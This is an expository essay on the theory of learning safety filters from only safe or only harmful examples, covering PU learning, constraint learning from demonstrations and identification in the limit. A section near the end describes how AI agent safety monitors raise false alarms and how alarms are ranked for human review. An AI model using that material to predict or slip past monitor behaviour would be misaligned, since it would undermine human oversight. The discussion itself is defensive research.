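This result requires the learner to be able to ask about any point. The corners of the triangle may be doses that no doctor would prescribe, but an expert still has to judge them correctly. If the behaviors are checklists of yes/no features, the learner can't ask about points between them. Half-spaces (the equivalent of half-planes in more dimensions) then become unlearnable again, because a half-space can exclude any single checklist while containing all the others. A text filter may face a similar difficulty, since a point halfway between two messages need not be a message.

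### One hidden harmful behavior

The difficulty with checklists is clearest in a very simple class, where at most one behavior is unsafe and nobody knows which, if any. No candidate rule excludes two behaviors, so the VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a class with more than one candidate.

A low average error is easy to guarantee when only one behavior is harmful. A filter can be built from the labels of 300 random behaviors. If the harmful one is among them, the filter blocks only that one and makes no errors. Otherwise, it permits everything, and by the rule of three its error is at most 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If use is spread evenly over a million behaviors, a filter that permits everything has an error of at most one in a million, even without labels.

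A learner cannot guarantee that a useful filter will never permit harm. Suppose one of a million possible behaviors is harmful, and the learner has checked 1,000 and found them all safe. The harmful one could be any of the other 999,000. If each is equally likely, a filter that permits 95 percent of all behaviors has about a 95 percent chance of permitting the harmful one. The learner can rule this out only by checking nearly every behavior. Hanneke and colleagues proved that certifying every checklist as safe takes one question per checklist. With 40 yes/no features, that is about 1.1 trillion questions. If there are infinitely many possible behaviors, no finite number of examples and questions is enough.

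The same proof applies to any larger class that contains these candidates. A large neural network can probably single out one message and treat it differently from all others. If so, the assumption that some network of that size separates safe messages from harmful ones is far too weak to guarantee that a learned rule never permits harm, though it may be enough for a low average error.

### Rules that must belong to the class

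The closure is not always one of the candidates. For half-planes it is a polygon, and a pump that can store only one straight line couldn't use it. A learner is *proper* if its output always belongs to the concept class. Natarajan showed that a proper learner can guarantee that it misses no harm only if the overlap of any two candidates is also a candidate. He conjectured that the same condition applies when the learner may make a few mistakes of both kinds.

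*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, June 2026) disproved the conjecture and found the right condition. The class must have a finite VC dimension, and for any tolerance, such as 1 percent, there must be a list of candidates that all contain the safe examples. No behavior outside the closure may appear in more than 1 percent of the list's entries, and the length of the list may depend on the tolerance but not on the examples. The learner picks an entry at random, so each harmful behavior has at most a 1 percent chance of being permitted. For some classes, no deterministic proper learner succeeds.

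Their counterexample shows why this doesn't guarantee that the filter never permits harm. Suppose the safe set is setting 1 alone, setting 2 alone, or both plus exactly one other setting, and the learner sees many examples of settings 1 and 2 and nothing else. The closure contains just those two settings, but it isn't a candidate, so a proper learner has to add a third. If it picks one at random from 1,000, it permits any particular harmful setting with a probability of at most one in 1,000, so the expected rate of missed harm is tiny. But the filter almost certainly permits something harmful, because the added setting is harmful unless it happens to be the third safe one. The closure avoids this problem, so it is the better choice for a developer who is free to use it.

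### Harmful examples alone

Incident reports and adversarial tests mostly supply harmful examples, not safe ones. A learner can apply the closure method to these to build a filter that blocks a behavior only if it belongs to every candidate harmful set that contains all the examples. The two-line proof then shows that everything the filter blocks is harmful. But the filter permits every behavior that the examples leave undecided, and some of those are harmful.

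Suppose the pump's only labels are the harmful settings (12, 3) and (5, 8). Any other setting could lie inside some small safe rectangle that avoids both. The closure therefore contains just these two settings, and the pump will deliver 13 or even 100 milliliters per hour for 3 hours. To never permit harm, it would have to permit only settings that no candidate harmful set contains. No such settings exist, so it would have to block everything. The pump needs at least one safe example before it can do anything useful and keep the guarantee.

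### One wrong label

The guarantee also requires every safe label to be correct. Suppose the nurses add (11, 3), the overdose they consider safe out of habit, to their three safe settings. The smallest rectangle now covers rates from 4 to 11, so the pump permits every overdose with a rate between 10 and 11 and a duration between 2 and 4. If the mislabeled setting were (100, 3), the pump would permit rates up to 100.

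More safe labels cannot fix this, because the closure only grows as they arrive. They also make it more likely that at least one label is wrong. If one in 1,000 of the settings that the nurses mark safe is harmful, the chance of at least one mistake is about 30 percent among 351 labels and 95 percent among 3,000. A harmful label at (10.5, 3), between two settings marked safe, would reveal an error, but not which label is wrong.

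The wrong concept class can also produce a rule that permits harm, even when every label is correct. Suppose again that overdose depends on the total amount of drug, with a limit of 30 milliliters. The settings (8, 3) and (6, 4) both deliver 24 milliliters and are safe. The smallest rectangle that contains them also contains (8, 4), which delivers 32 milliliters and is an overdose.

### Inferring limits from safe demonstrations

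Roboticists use similar reasoning to learn what a robot should avoid by watching experts who stay safe. To infer harm from safe demonstrations, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that the expert always takes the most efficient safe route. Any more efficient route to the same goal must then be unsafe, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

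They tested this on a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped area that the expert avoids. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are initially 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible unsafe sets. They counted how many remained possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Using safe routes only | Adding the inferred unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
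| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three possibilities concern two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. Any more efficient route passes through both cells or neither, so further demonstrations of this kind can't show which possibility is true.

The inferred routes cut the version space by a factor of almost 100, but they don't enlarge the area that a robot can enter with a guarantee. The four demonstrations pass through 17 cells, and marking the other eight as unsafe is always consistent with the evidence, so the closure contains only those 17. The cells that the method proves unsafe are not a good guide to safety by themselves, because Chou and colleagues proved that the method can identify only the outer layer of an unsafe area, one time step deep. A robot that avoided only this layer would be relying on the closure of the harmful side.

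The robot can identify more states as safe if it assumes more about the shape of the unsafe area. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) assume that this area is made up of boxes. If it is a single box containing a known unsafe point, and a safe route crosses the straight line between that point and another state, then the other state must be safe too. To check a state, their program assumes the state is unsafe and searches for an arrangement of boxes that fits all the data. If none exists, the state is guaranteed to be safe.

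This guarantee can fail if the program assumes fewer boxes than there are. Chou and colleagues point out that data alone can never set an upper limit on the number of boxes, since there may be an obstacle that no demonstration has gone near. Assuming too many boxes keeps the guarantee but shrinks the guaranteed area.

Later methods are designed to get more information from each demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that chooses start and goal points close to a suspected obstacle, so that the expert has to pass along its edge. This is similar to Valiant's questions. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use safe demonstrations to learn how the machine moves. They then simulate routes that would earn more reward than the expert's,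 and train a neural network to treat these as unsafe. In simulated tests, their method led to safer behavior than earlier methods that also learn from fixed data, without anyone having to record a dangerous route. But fitting a network to simulated examples does not produce a closure, so the never-permit proof doesn't apply to their method.

A learned limit may also differ from what its users expect. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who never hits a tree and never drives toward one too fast to stop. They prove that, under idealized conditions, a standard method recovers all the states from which a crash is inevitable, not just the places where the trees are. The learned limit is helpful for the same car, but it would permit a truck with weaker brakes to reach speeds at which the truck can no longer stop.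 *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on this result and notes that the method may also treat safe states as unsafe if the experts never visit them, which is a more benign error.

### Convex hulls, from driving to language models

Most of these methods require knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) dropped this requirement in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Here the item to judge is a *policy*, a complete way of acting, such as a style of driving. They describe each policy by its expected totals for features such as speed or crashes. A policy is safe if certain weighted sums of these totals stay below certain limits, but the weights and limits are unknown.

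Each limit defines a half-space, so the safe set is convex, and any mixture of safe policies is safe. The learner therefore permits the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, which is every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrations' totals. Lindner and colleagues proved that every policy in the hull is safe and that no larger set has the same guarantee.

As the sedative example showed, a hull can still block almost everything useful. We can rule this out by assuming that each demonstrator pursues some goal optimally and that these goals are also weighted sums of the features. Optimal policies then lie at the corners of the safe set, and there are finitely many corners, so enough demonstrations will reveal all the ones that matter. But the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

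They tested the method in a simulated four-way intersection. It learned from cars turning left and right and had to drive straight. It stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also drove well. When the program could not find a policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the intersection. Methods that inferred a reward from the demonstrations usually avoided crashes but often broke speed limits or drove too close to other cars.

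The guarantee limits only expected totals, so a policy that crashes occasionally can still count as safe. It also depends on every demonstration being safe. When the learner must estimate the totals from a sample of drives, a policy in the hull may exceed a limit by a small amount, and there is a small probability that it exceeds the limit by more.

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) applied the idea to text, using the thousands of numbers that represent a sentence inside a language model. In 4,096 dimensions, a hull needs at least 4,097 examples to have any volume, and computing it exactly is infeasible. They instead trained a shape with flat faces to separate sentences labeled safe from sentences labeled unsafe. It classified between 84 and 91 percent of test cases correctly on three models, while an ordinary neural classifier of similar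 size reached between 88 and 97 percent. The trained shape can also steer a model's answers away from harm, which made attacks succeed less often. But it misclassifies some safe sentences as unsafe and some unsafe ones as safe, so it doesn't provide the guarantee that motivated the method.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) follows up this work and reports that the learned boundary settled on two flat faces. This suggests the boundary may be fairly simple, which would help reduce average error. It would not restore the guarantee of never permitting harm when learning from safe examples alone, because even a single flat face in an unknown position defines a half-space, and half-spaces fail the intersection test.

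## Learning from one kind of label and an unlabeled pool

Many organizations have a short list of known incidents and a huge log that nobody has reviewed. The log helps because it shows what people normally do. If nurses use a setting thousands of times and it never appears in an incident report, it is probably safe. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning makes this inference precise. "Positive" refers to the labeled class, which for incident reports is the harmful one. PU learning's guarantees limit how often the filter is wrong, but they don't ensure that it never permits harm.

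### Harm that nobody reports

Suppose a hospital's log holds a million infusions, of which 1,000 were overdoses, and staff reported 200 of these. The *class prior*, α, is the share of all behaviors that are harmful, labeled or not, here 0.1 percent. The *label frequency*, c, is the share of harmful behaviors that have a label, here 20 percent. The hospital knows neither number. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that an example without a label may be truly negative or a positive that nobody selected for labeling.

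Most PU methods assume that the labeled cases are *selected completely at random*. For the hospital, this means that every overdose has the same 20 percent chance of a report, so the reports are a fair sample of all overdoses. In 2008, Charles Elkan and Keith Noto used this assumption to correct an ordinary classifier:

1. Train a classifier to tell reported infusions from all the others. As *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) notes, it estimates the chance that an infusion has a label, not the chance that it is harmful.
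2. By the fair-sample assumption, the chance of a report is c times the chance of harm.
3. Divide the classifier's estimate by c.

If staff report 20 percent of overdoses, an infusion with a 60 percent chance of being an overdose has a 12 percent chance of being reported as one, and dividing by 0.2 recovers the 60 percent. If the hospital wrongly assumes that staff report half of all overdoses, it gets 24 percent and estimates that the log contains 400 overdoses instead of 1,000.

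The wrong c can have an even worse effect on the filter. No infusion has more than a 20 percent chance of a report, so with the wrong c no infusion's estimated probability of harm exceeds 40 percent. A filter that blocks infusions more likely to be harmful than safe would then block nothing.

The data don't determine c without further assumptions. The 200 reports could cover all overdoses, a fifth of 1,000, or 2 percent of 10,000. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that a lack of labels can always mean either that positives are rare or that they are rarely labeled. A common solution is to assume that every case in some recognizable group is positive. If every infusion above 100 milliliters per hour is an overdose and 20 percent of those infusions have reports, then c is 20 percent.

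According to Bekker and colleagues, all the usual assumptions attribute as many missing labels as possible to infrequent labeling, so these assumptions favor the highest α that fits the data. Overestimating α is safer for a harm filter than underestimating it, but only if the reports are a fair sample. If staff never report some kind of overdose, the estimate of α can leave out those cases.

### Measuring error without safe labels

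When α is known, a developer can estimate a filter's ordinary error without a single safe label. Let M be the share of harmful behaviors that the filter permits, and F the share of safe behaviors that it blocks. Then

error = αM + (1−α)F

The reports give an estimate of M, but F seems to require safe examples. The pool provides a way around this. Let B be the share of the pool that the filter blocks. This consists of the harmful behaviors it catches and the safe ones it blocks by mistake:

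B = α(1−M) + (1−α)F

Solving for (1−α)F and substituting it into the first equation gives

error = B − α + 2αM

Suppose α is 0.1 percent, and a filter blocks 0.3 percent of the log and misses 10 percent of the reported overdoses. Its error is 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.22 percent. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) credits this way of rewriting the error to Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues.

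Rare harm requires a very large pool. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) derives an error bound that multiplies the uncertainty from the reports, but not from the pool, by α, the total share of harm. At 99 percent confidence, 200 reports contribute about 0.01 percentage points and a pool of a million contributes about 0.15, before counting the richness of the concept class. The pool's contribution alone is larger than α. The bound is cautious, because rare events fluctuate less than it allows for, but it shows that the pool can be the main source of uncertainty.

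The formula also fails when a large neural network memorizes its training data. Suppose a network blocks the 200 reported infusions and nothing else. It appears to miss no harm, so M is 0, and it blocks 0.02 percent of the log. The formula then gives an error of −0.08 percent, which is impossible. The network's true error is 0.08 percent, because it misses the other 800 overdoses. Training minimizes the estimated error, so it favors this kind of memorizing.

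Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this by counting a negative estimate of false alarms as zero. With this change alone, the memorizing network would still look perfect, so their training procedure also steps backward whenever the estimate turns negative. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead use the absolute value, which penalizes a negative estimate directly. They found this simpler, with similar or slightly better accuracy.

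### Blocking as little of the pool as possible

The learner does not need α if the true harmful set is in the concept class. It considers only the candidates that contain every reported harm, and picks the one that covers the least of the pool. For the pump, this means permitting the rectangle that holds the most logged settings without including any that staff reported as an overdose. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, credit the method to Bing Liu and colleagues (2002). It works for two reasons:

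1. A candidate that contains many fairly sampled harms misses few of the others. By the earlier PAC calculation for the pump, 1,850 reports limit the share of missed overdoses to 1 percent.
2. The true harmful set also contains every report, so the chosen candidate covers no more of the pool than the true set does. It can cover extra safe behaviors only by leaving out at least as many harmful ones. Apart from sampling error in the pool, false alarms are therefore no more frequent than missed harms.

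Incident reports supply harmful cases that people have already found, so there is no need to label many random examples to find a few harmful ones. This makes PU learning attractive when harms are rare, as long as the reports are a representative sample of the harmful cases.

For infinite classes, the required numbers of reports and pool items are each proportional to

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension. This is nearly the same rate as for learning from both kinds of label. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that no method can do much better on the number of reports.

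How large the pool must be depends partly on the *claw number*, the largest number h for which there are arbitrarily large collections of behaviors where, for any h behaviors in the collection, some candidate leaves out exactly those and contains all the rest. If the claw number is 0, a learner needs no pool, and this same condition decides whether the closure method can learn from safe examples alone with few false alarms. If it is greater than 0, the pool must in the worst case contain at least on the order of (h + ln(1/δ))/ε items.

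The pump's claw number depends on whether nurses label safe or harmful settings. If they label safe settings, it is 0, because any rectangle containing the other settings also contains a setting in the middle of them. If they report harmful settings, it is 1, because a tiny safe rectangle can contain any one of a thousand scattered settings and leave all the others in the candidate harmful set. So the hospital needs its log to learn from incident reports, but could learn without it from enough safe examples.

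### When no candidate is perfect

In practice, the concept class often doesn't contain the true harmful set. A learner given α can still minimize the error formula, using on the order of d/ε² reports and as many pool items. Without α, the learner can't determine how much weight to give a missed harm relative to a blocked log entry.

It could simply minimize B + M, the share of the pool it blocks plus the share of reports it misses. Substituting the equation for B turns this sum into α + (1−α)(M + F). The learner therefore minimizes M + F, whatever α is. But when harm is rare, average error gives F far more weight than M. Suppose one behavior in 1,000 is harmful and there are two candidates:

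| | Harm missed (M) | Safe behaviors blocked (F) | M + F | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Candidate B | 0% | 40% | 40% | 39.96% |

The learner picks candidate B, which has about 800 times the average error of candidate A.

Mansouri and Ben-David proved that, apart from sampling error, the average error of this learner is at most

max(α, 1−α) / min(α, 1−α)

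times the error of the best candidate. For harm at one in 1,000, this factor is 999. As a guarantee on average error, it is almost worthless. A filter that permits everything has an error of only 0.1 percent, so the guarantee improves on it only if the best candidate is wrong less than about once in a million behaviors.

They also proved that no learner can guarantee a smaller factor without knowing more about α. For example, every report and every log entry might contain the same message, which is harmful in some contexts but not others, and the filter has no information about the context. The reports and the log would look identical whether the message was harmful once in 1,000 times or 999 times in 1,000. Blocking the message is wrong 99.9 percent of the time in the first case, and permitting it is wrong 99.9 percent of the time in the second. In either case, the other choice is wrong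 only 0.1 percent of the time.

This result is less damaging for safety filters than a factor of 999 suggests. A developer usually knows that harm is rare, which rules out the second case. Even a rough estimate of α helps a lot. Mansouri and Ben-David's formula gives a factor of 3 if the estimate is twice the true α, and 19 if it is ten times as large. Underestimates are more dangerous, because the factor grows without limit as the estimate falls toward half the true value.

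If the reports are a fair sample, a learner with no estimate still gets close to the lowest M + F in its class. A developer who considers a missed harm hundreds of times worse than a false alarm may well prefer a low M + F to a low average error, and candidate B might be the right choice for them.

### When reports are not a fair sample

Incident reports are rarely a fair sample. Staff are more likely to report an overdose that causes an immediate reaction than one that damages an organ over several weeks. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) gives a medical example in which the confirmed cases come from a specialized program at one hospital, while the unlabeled records come from the whole country. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that harmful behavior also changes over time, and that spammers and malware authors change theirs deliberately to avoid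 detection.

Mansouri and Ben-David measure the bias in the reports with a ratio r. For each kind of harm, they divide its share of the reports by its share of all harm, and r is the lowest result. If long infusions cause 20 percent of all overdoses but only 2 percent of the reported ones, r is at most 0.1.

When the true harmful set is in the class, the method of covering the least of the pool still works, but it needs about 1/r times as many reports. For the pump with r = 0.1, that means 18,500 reports instead of 1,850. This increase is provably nearly unavoidable, but the learner needs neither α nor a larger pool. If staff never report some kind of harm, r is 0 and no number of reports is enough.

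The cost is much higher if the reports also include behaviors that never occur where the filter will run, such as settings from another hospital's pumps. Suppose k numbers between 0 and 1 describe each behavior, and the harmful and safe behaviors in use are always at least 2γ apart. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that, in the worst case, the total number of reports and pool items must be at least roughly

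(1 + 1/(2γ))^(k/2)

With γ = 0.1 and k = 20, this is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Including the constants lowers it to about 48 million when ε and δ are both 0.01. The result holds even for a class with a VC dimension of 1 and even if at least half of all behaviors are harmful, so the large number isn't due to a rich class or rare harm.

Their method for this setting divides the space into small boxes and discards any report from a box that contains no pool item. With γ = 0.1, the method needs 200 boxes for the pump's two numbers, but about 10³³ for 20 numbers. Real behaviors may occupy only a small part of such a space, which would make the problem much easier, but a developer would have to justify that assumption too.

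Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a solution for cases where harm changes but safe behavior stays the same. Ordinary email, for example, changes more slowly than spam. The developer needs old reports of harm, an unlabeled pool from the same period, and a new unlabeled pool.

1. Apply PU learning to the old reports and the old pool to estimate how likely each old item is to be safe.
2. Weight the old pool by these probabilities, so that it can stand in for a set of safe examples.
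3. Learn from these safe examples and the new pool, with safe now as the labeled side.

The new harms can be completely different from the old ones. But the method requires knowing the share of harm in both pools, and it may classify a new kind of safe behavior as harmful. If safe and harmful behavior both change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or assumptions.

### Pools that contain irrelevant data

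Lee and colleagues also allow the pool to be unrepresentative. It can contain irrelevant items, provided that it doesn't leave out anything common. In the simplest version of their assumption, no group of behaviors is more than 1/σ times as common in use as in the pool. If half of the pool is irrelevant and the rest is typical of use, σ is 1/2.

A learner can then provably achieve a low average error for any class with finite VC dimension d, including half-planes. Ignoring logarithms, the numbers of labeled examples and pool items each grow as d/(εσ)², so a pool that is half irrelevant requires four times as many of each as a fully relevant one. Under a weaker version of the assumption, the exponent can rise from 2 to 4. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1/2, the multiplier of d then rises from 40,000 to 1.6 billion.

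Picking the candidate that covers the least of the pool no longer works by itself. Suppose technicians test pumps overnight at 50 milliliters per hour for 10 hours, and these tests outnumber real infusions in the log. No patient is connected, so the tests produce no incident reports. The rectangle that holds the most log entries without a report may then contain the tests and exclude every real infusion.

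Lee and colleagues solve this by repeating the method about 1/ε times. After each round, the learner removes the log entries inside the rectangle it found and looks for the best rectangle for the remaining entries. After the last round, the pump permits any setting in at least one of the rectangles.

This keeps the average error low, but the pump now permits 50 milliliters per hour for 10 hours, which is a massive overdose. The error bound doesn't account for this setting because nurses never use it, but an attacker might.

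### Choosing which cases to review

A hospital could also ask experts to review selected log entries. An expert might confirm an overdose only if the record describes the patient's reaction, and otherwise be unable to tell. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) analyzes a model of this situation in which the expert confirms each harmful case with probability ω, and every other query gives the learner no information.

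Their learner asks only about cases where the remaining candidates disagree. When the true set is in the class, the number of queries grows as ln(1/ε), where ε is the error, apart from slowly growing terms. Reducing the error from 1 percent to 0.01 percent roughly doubles the number of queries. If experts confirm 20 percent of harmful cases, the bound on queries is five times as high as if they confirmed all of them.

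The bound also grows with the square of the *disagreement coefficient*, which measures how many cases nearly correct candidates still disagree on. If each candidate can single out a different small group of cases, this coefficient can be very large, and most of the saving disappears.

The learner does not need to know α in advance. It starts with an upper limit that allows any share of harm, and lowers that limit when experts confirm too few of the disputed cases.

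### Learning a robot's limits

Robots that learn what to avoid from expert demonstrations have only safe examples as labels. Peng and Billard (2024) were the first to treat this as a positive-unlabeled (PU) learning problem, in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*. They train a simulated robot to earn more reward than the expert. Its routes probably break some unknown rule, but nobody knows where, so the states along them form the unlabeled pool.

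One method separates the two sets of states with a classifier and applies Elkan and Noto's correction. This requires the expert and the robot to visit safe states in similar proportions. It also requires the label frequency, which the user sets according to their belief about how much of the space is unsafe.

Because the fair-sample assumption could be unrealistic, Peng and Billard dropped it in a later paper, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024). The new method treats a state as reliably unsafe if it is far enough from every demonstrated state, then trains an ordinary classifier on the demonstrations and these unsafe states.

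In one test of the method, a simulated robot arm had to infer a speed limit from 30 demonstrations. The arm broke the true limit in 3.5 percent of its steps, compared with 28.1 percent for an earlier method. In an obstacle task, the learned rule identified 94 percent of the unsafe states, but more than half of the states it marked as unsafe were safe.

The results depend heavily on the distance threshold. At zero, almost every state that the expert did not visit counts as unsafe. As the threshold rises, the rule permits more states, including more unsafe ones. Peng and Billard describe the threshold as the user's belief about the size of the unsafe region, so the method still depends on a guess much like α.

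### Finding false alarms from AI monitors

Developers of AI agents use monitors to flag sequences of actions that look unsafe. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39 and 58 percent of the alarms in four test settings were false. They used PU learning to rank the alarms so that people would review those most likely to be false first. The labeled data were 40 examples per setting verified as safe, and the alarms were the unlabeled pool.

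The fair-sample assumption fails here by design, because the monitor had passed all the verified examples, while reviewers want to find the safe cases it flagged. Yan and colleagues therefore adjust the safe examples to look more like alarms, and avoid treating every alarm as unsafe during training. Of the 510 alarms in their main test, 239 were false. The table shows how many of these false alarms a reviewer would find by checking only the top of each queue, averaged over repeated runs for methods that involve randomness.

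| Order of the queue | False alarms in the first 27 | False alarms in the first 104 |
|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 12.7 | 48.7 |
| Monitor's own score | 12.0 | 50.0 |
| Non-negative PU learning (Kiryo and colleagues) | 12.7 | 52.3 |
| A small language model judging each case again | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 | 65.0 |

The standard PU method did no better than chance on the first 27 alarms, and only slightly better on the first 104. The adapted method did much better, and also beat the strongest PU alternative in a larger test with 4,054 alarms. But about one in six of the alarms it ranked as most likely false was genuine. Yan and colleagues use the ranking only to decide what people review first, and keep every alarm active until someone has checked it.

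## What unlimited examples can and cannot settle

Some of the guarantees so far need millions of examples, and stronger versions need more. With an unlimited supply, a learner might eventually find the exact safe set, and its filter would then make no mistakes. E. Mark Gold studied this possibility in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold was studying how languages are learned, so later papers call each candidate set a "language", but the results apply to sets of any kind of behavior.

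### Gold's game

Gold's model is a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know a numbered list of candidate safe sets, which may be infinite. (A collection that fits on such a list is *countable*.)

1. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the true safe set.
2. In each round, it shows the learner one safe behavior. It can choose any order, but every safe behavior must appear eventually.
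3. After each round, the learner names a candidate. Nobody tells it whether it is right.

To identify the set in the limit, the learner must eventually settle on the right candidate for good.

For some collections of possible harm definitions, no learner is guaranteed to settle on the right one, even with unlimited examples of safe messages. Suppose the possible messages are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are safe or exactly one is harmful. An adversary withholds message 1 and shows the others one at a time. If the learner never guesses that message 1 is harmful, then it is harmful and the learner has failed. If the learner does guess this, the adversary shows message 1 and repeats this with the lowest-numbered message that has not yet appeared. If this goes on forever, every message appears, so all of them are safe, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

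Safe examples can rule out a candidate set that leaves out some safe messages, because one of those messages will eventually appear, but they can never rule out a set that contains every safe message and some harmful ones, because every safe example fits it.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which countable collections avoid this problem. Each candidate must have a *telltale*, which is a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it also contains. The learner then names the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples and whose whole telltale has appeared. This works because every wrong candidate that comes before the true set fails in one of two ways:

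- If it leaves out part of the true set, an example eventually rules it out.
- If it contains the true set and more, its telltale includes something outside the true set, so the whole telltale never appears.

In the example of the numbered messages, the set of all messages has no telltale. Any finite set of messages leaves some message out, and the candidate that excludes only that message contains the whole finite set.

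A collection can meet Angluin's condition even if one candidate contains all the others. Suppose candidate 1 is all the whole numbers, candidate 2 is the multiples of 2, candidate 3 is the multiples of 3, and so on. Candidate 1 fits any examples, but the number 6 alone is a telltale for the multiples of 6, since any candidate that contains 6 contains all its multiples. The learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly uses this collection to illustrate an impossible case.

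Labeling both safe and harmful messages removes the problem for every countable collection of candidate sets, if every possible message eventually appears with a correct label. The learner names the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate differs from the true set on at least one message, and that message's label rules it out. Only finitely many candidates come before the true set, so the learner eventually reaches it and stays there. But this requires a label for every possible message, including ones that nobody would ever send.

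### Producing safe behavior

A system that chooses its own outputs only needs to find new behaviors inside the safe set, not identify the whole set. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a learner can eventually do this from safe examples alone, for every countable collection of infinite sets. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls the result surprising, given how rarely a learner can identify the whole set.

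In each round, their learner does roughly the following:

1. Take the candidates it has considered so far that fit all the examples. It adds one more candidate from the list in each round.
2. Keep only those that lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits.
3. Output a new behavior from the last candidate it kept.

Eventually, the examples rule out every earlier candidate that leaves out part of the true set. The true set then lies inside all the remaining earlier candidates, so the learner keeps it. Any later candidate the learner keeps must lie inside the true set, so outputs drawn from it are safe.

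An even simpler method works for the numbered messages. In each round, the learner outputs a message numbered higher than the number of rounds so far and higher than any message it has seen. If message 500 is the harmful one, the learner can't output it after round 500, even though it never determines whether a harmful message exists.

The drawback is that the original algorithm's outputs can make up a vanishing share of the safe set, according to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026). A later algorithm by Kleinberg and Fan Wei covers at least half of the set, by a formal measure. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the learner is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples, which can make up the other half.

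### Judging another system's outputs

A safety filter must judge whatever behaviors it is given, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result doesn't apply to it. Karbasi and colleagues studied a closely related task, in which a detector sees examples of correct statements and can check whether a language model would produce any particular statement. The detector must eventually settle on an answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. If we replace "correct" with "safe", this is the task of auditing a model for harmful outputs.

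They proved that a detector can do this from correct examples alone exactly when a learner could identify the set of correct statements. The proof has two halves:

- If a learner can identify the set, the detector compares the model's outputs with the learner's current guess, checking more statements in each round. Once the guess is right, any false output eventually turns up.
- If a detector exists, a learner can run it on each candidate, as if that candidate were everything some model would say. The learner names the first candidate that fits the examples and that the detector clears. The examples rule out candidates that leave out correct statements, and the detector rules out the ones that contain false statements.

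For most collections, no amount of correct text is enough to build a reliable detector. Labeled false statements make detection possible for every countable collection, and Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback.

I think the support is weaker than Karbasi and colleagues suggest. Their detector checks whether the model would produce a statement only after someone has labeled that statement false. It works only because people eventually label every false statement, and it doesn't use the label on one statement to judge any other. As a filter, it would block only the harms that people had already labeled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong.

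### Wanted but not harmful

Chatbot developers usually have examples of good answers and of harmful ones. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this situation with two unknown sets, a wanted set K and a harmful set H, which may overlap. An adversary shows the learner every member of both sets, labeled K or H. The learner must produce new items that are in K but not in H. If only finitely many such items exist, it must eventually report that it can't continue.

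The learner gets much less information in this setting than it would from safe and harmful labels, which make identification possible. A K label doesn't mean that an item is safe, because the same item may later appear with an H label. Items outside both sets never appear. The learner can therefore confirm from an H label that an item is harmful, but it can never confirm that an item is safe.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved that identifying the safe part of K is impossible for some collections. Generating from it can be impossible too, even when safe answers never run out. Suppose a chatbot can give infinitely many answers about each of three subjects. Weapons answers are always harmful and never wanted, and cooking answers are never harmful. The learner also knows that one of the following is true:

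- **Medicine is mostly safe.** For some number n, users want the first n cooking answers and all the medicine answers, and only the first n medicine answers are harmful.
- **Medicine is harmful.** Users want all the cooking and medicine answers, and every medicine answer is harmful.

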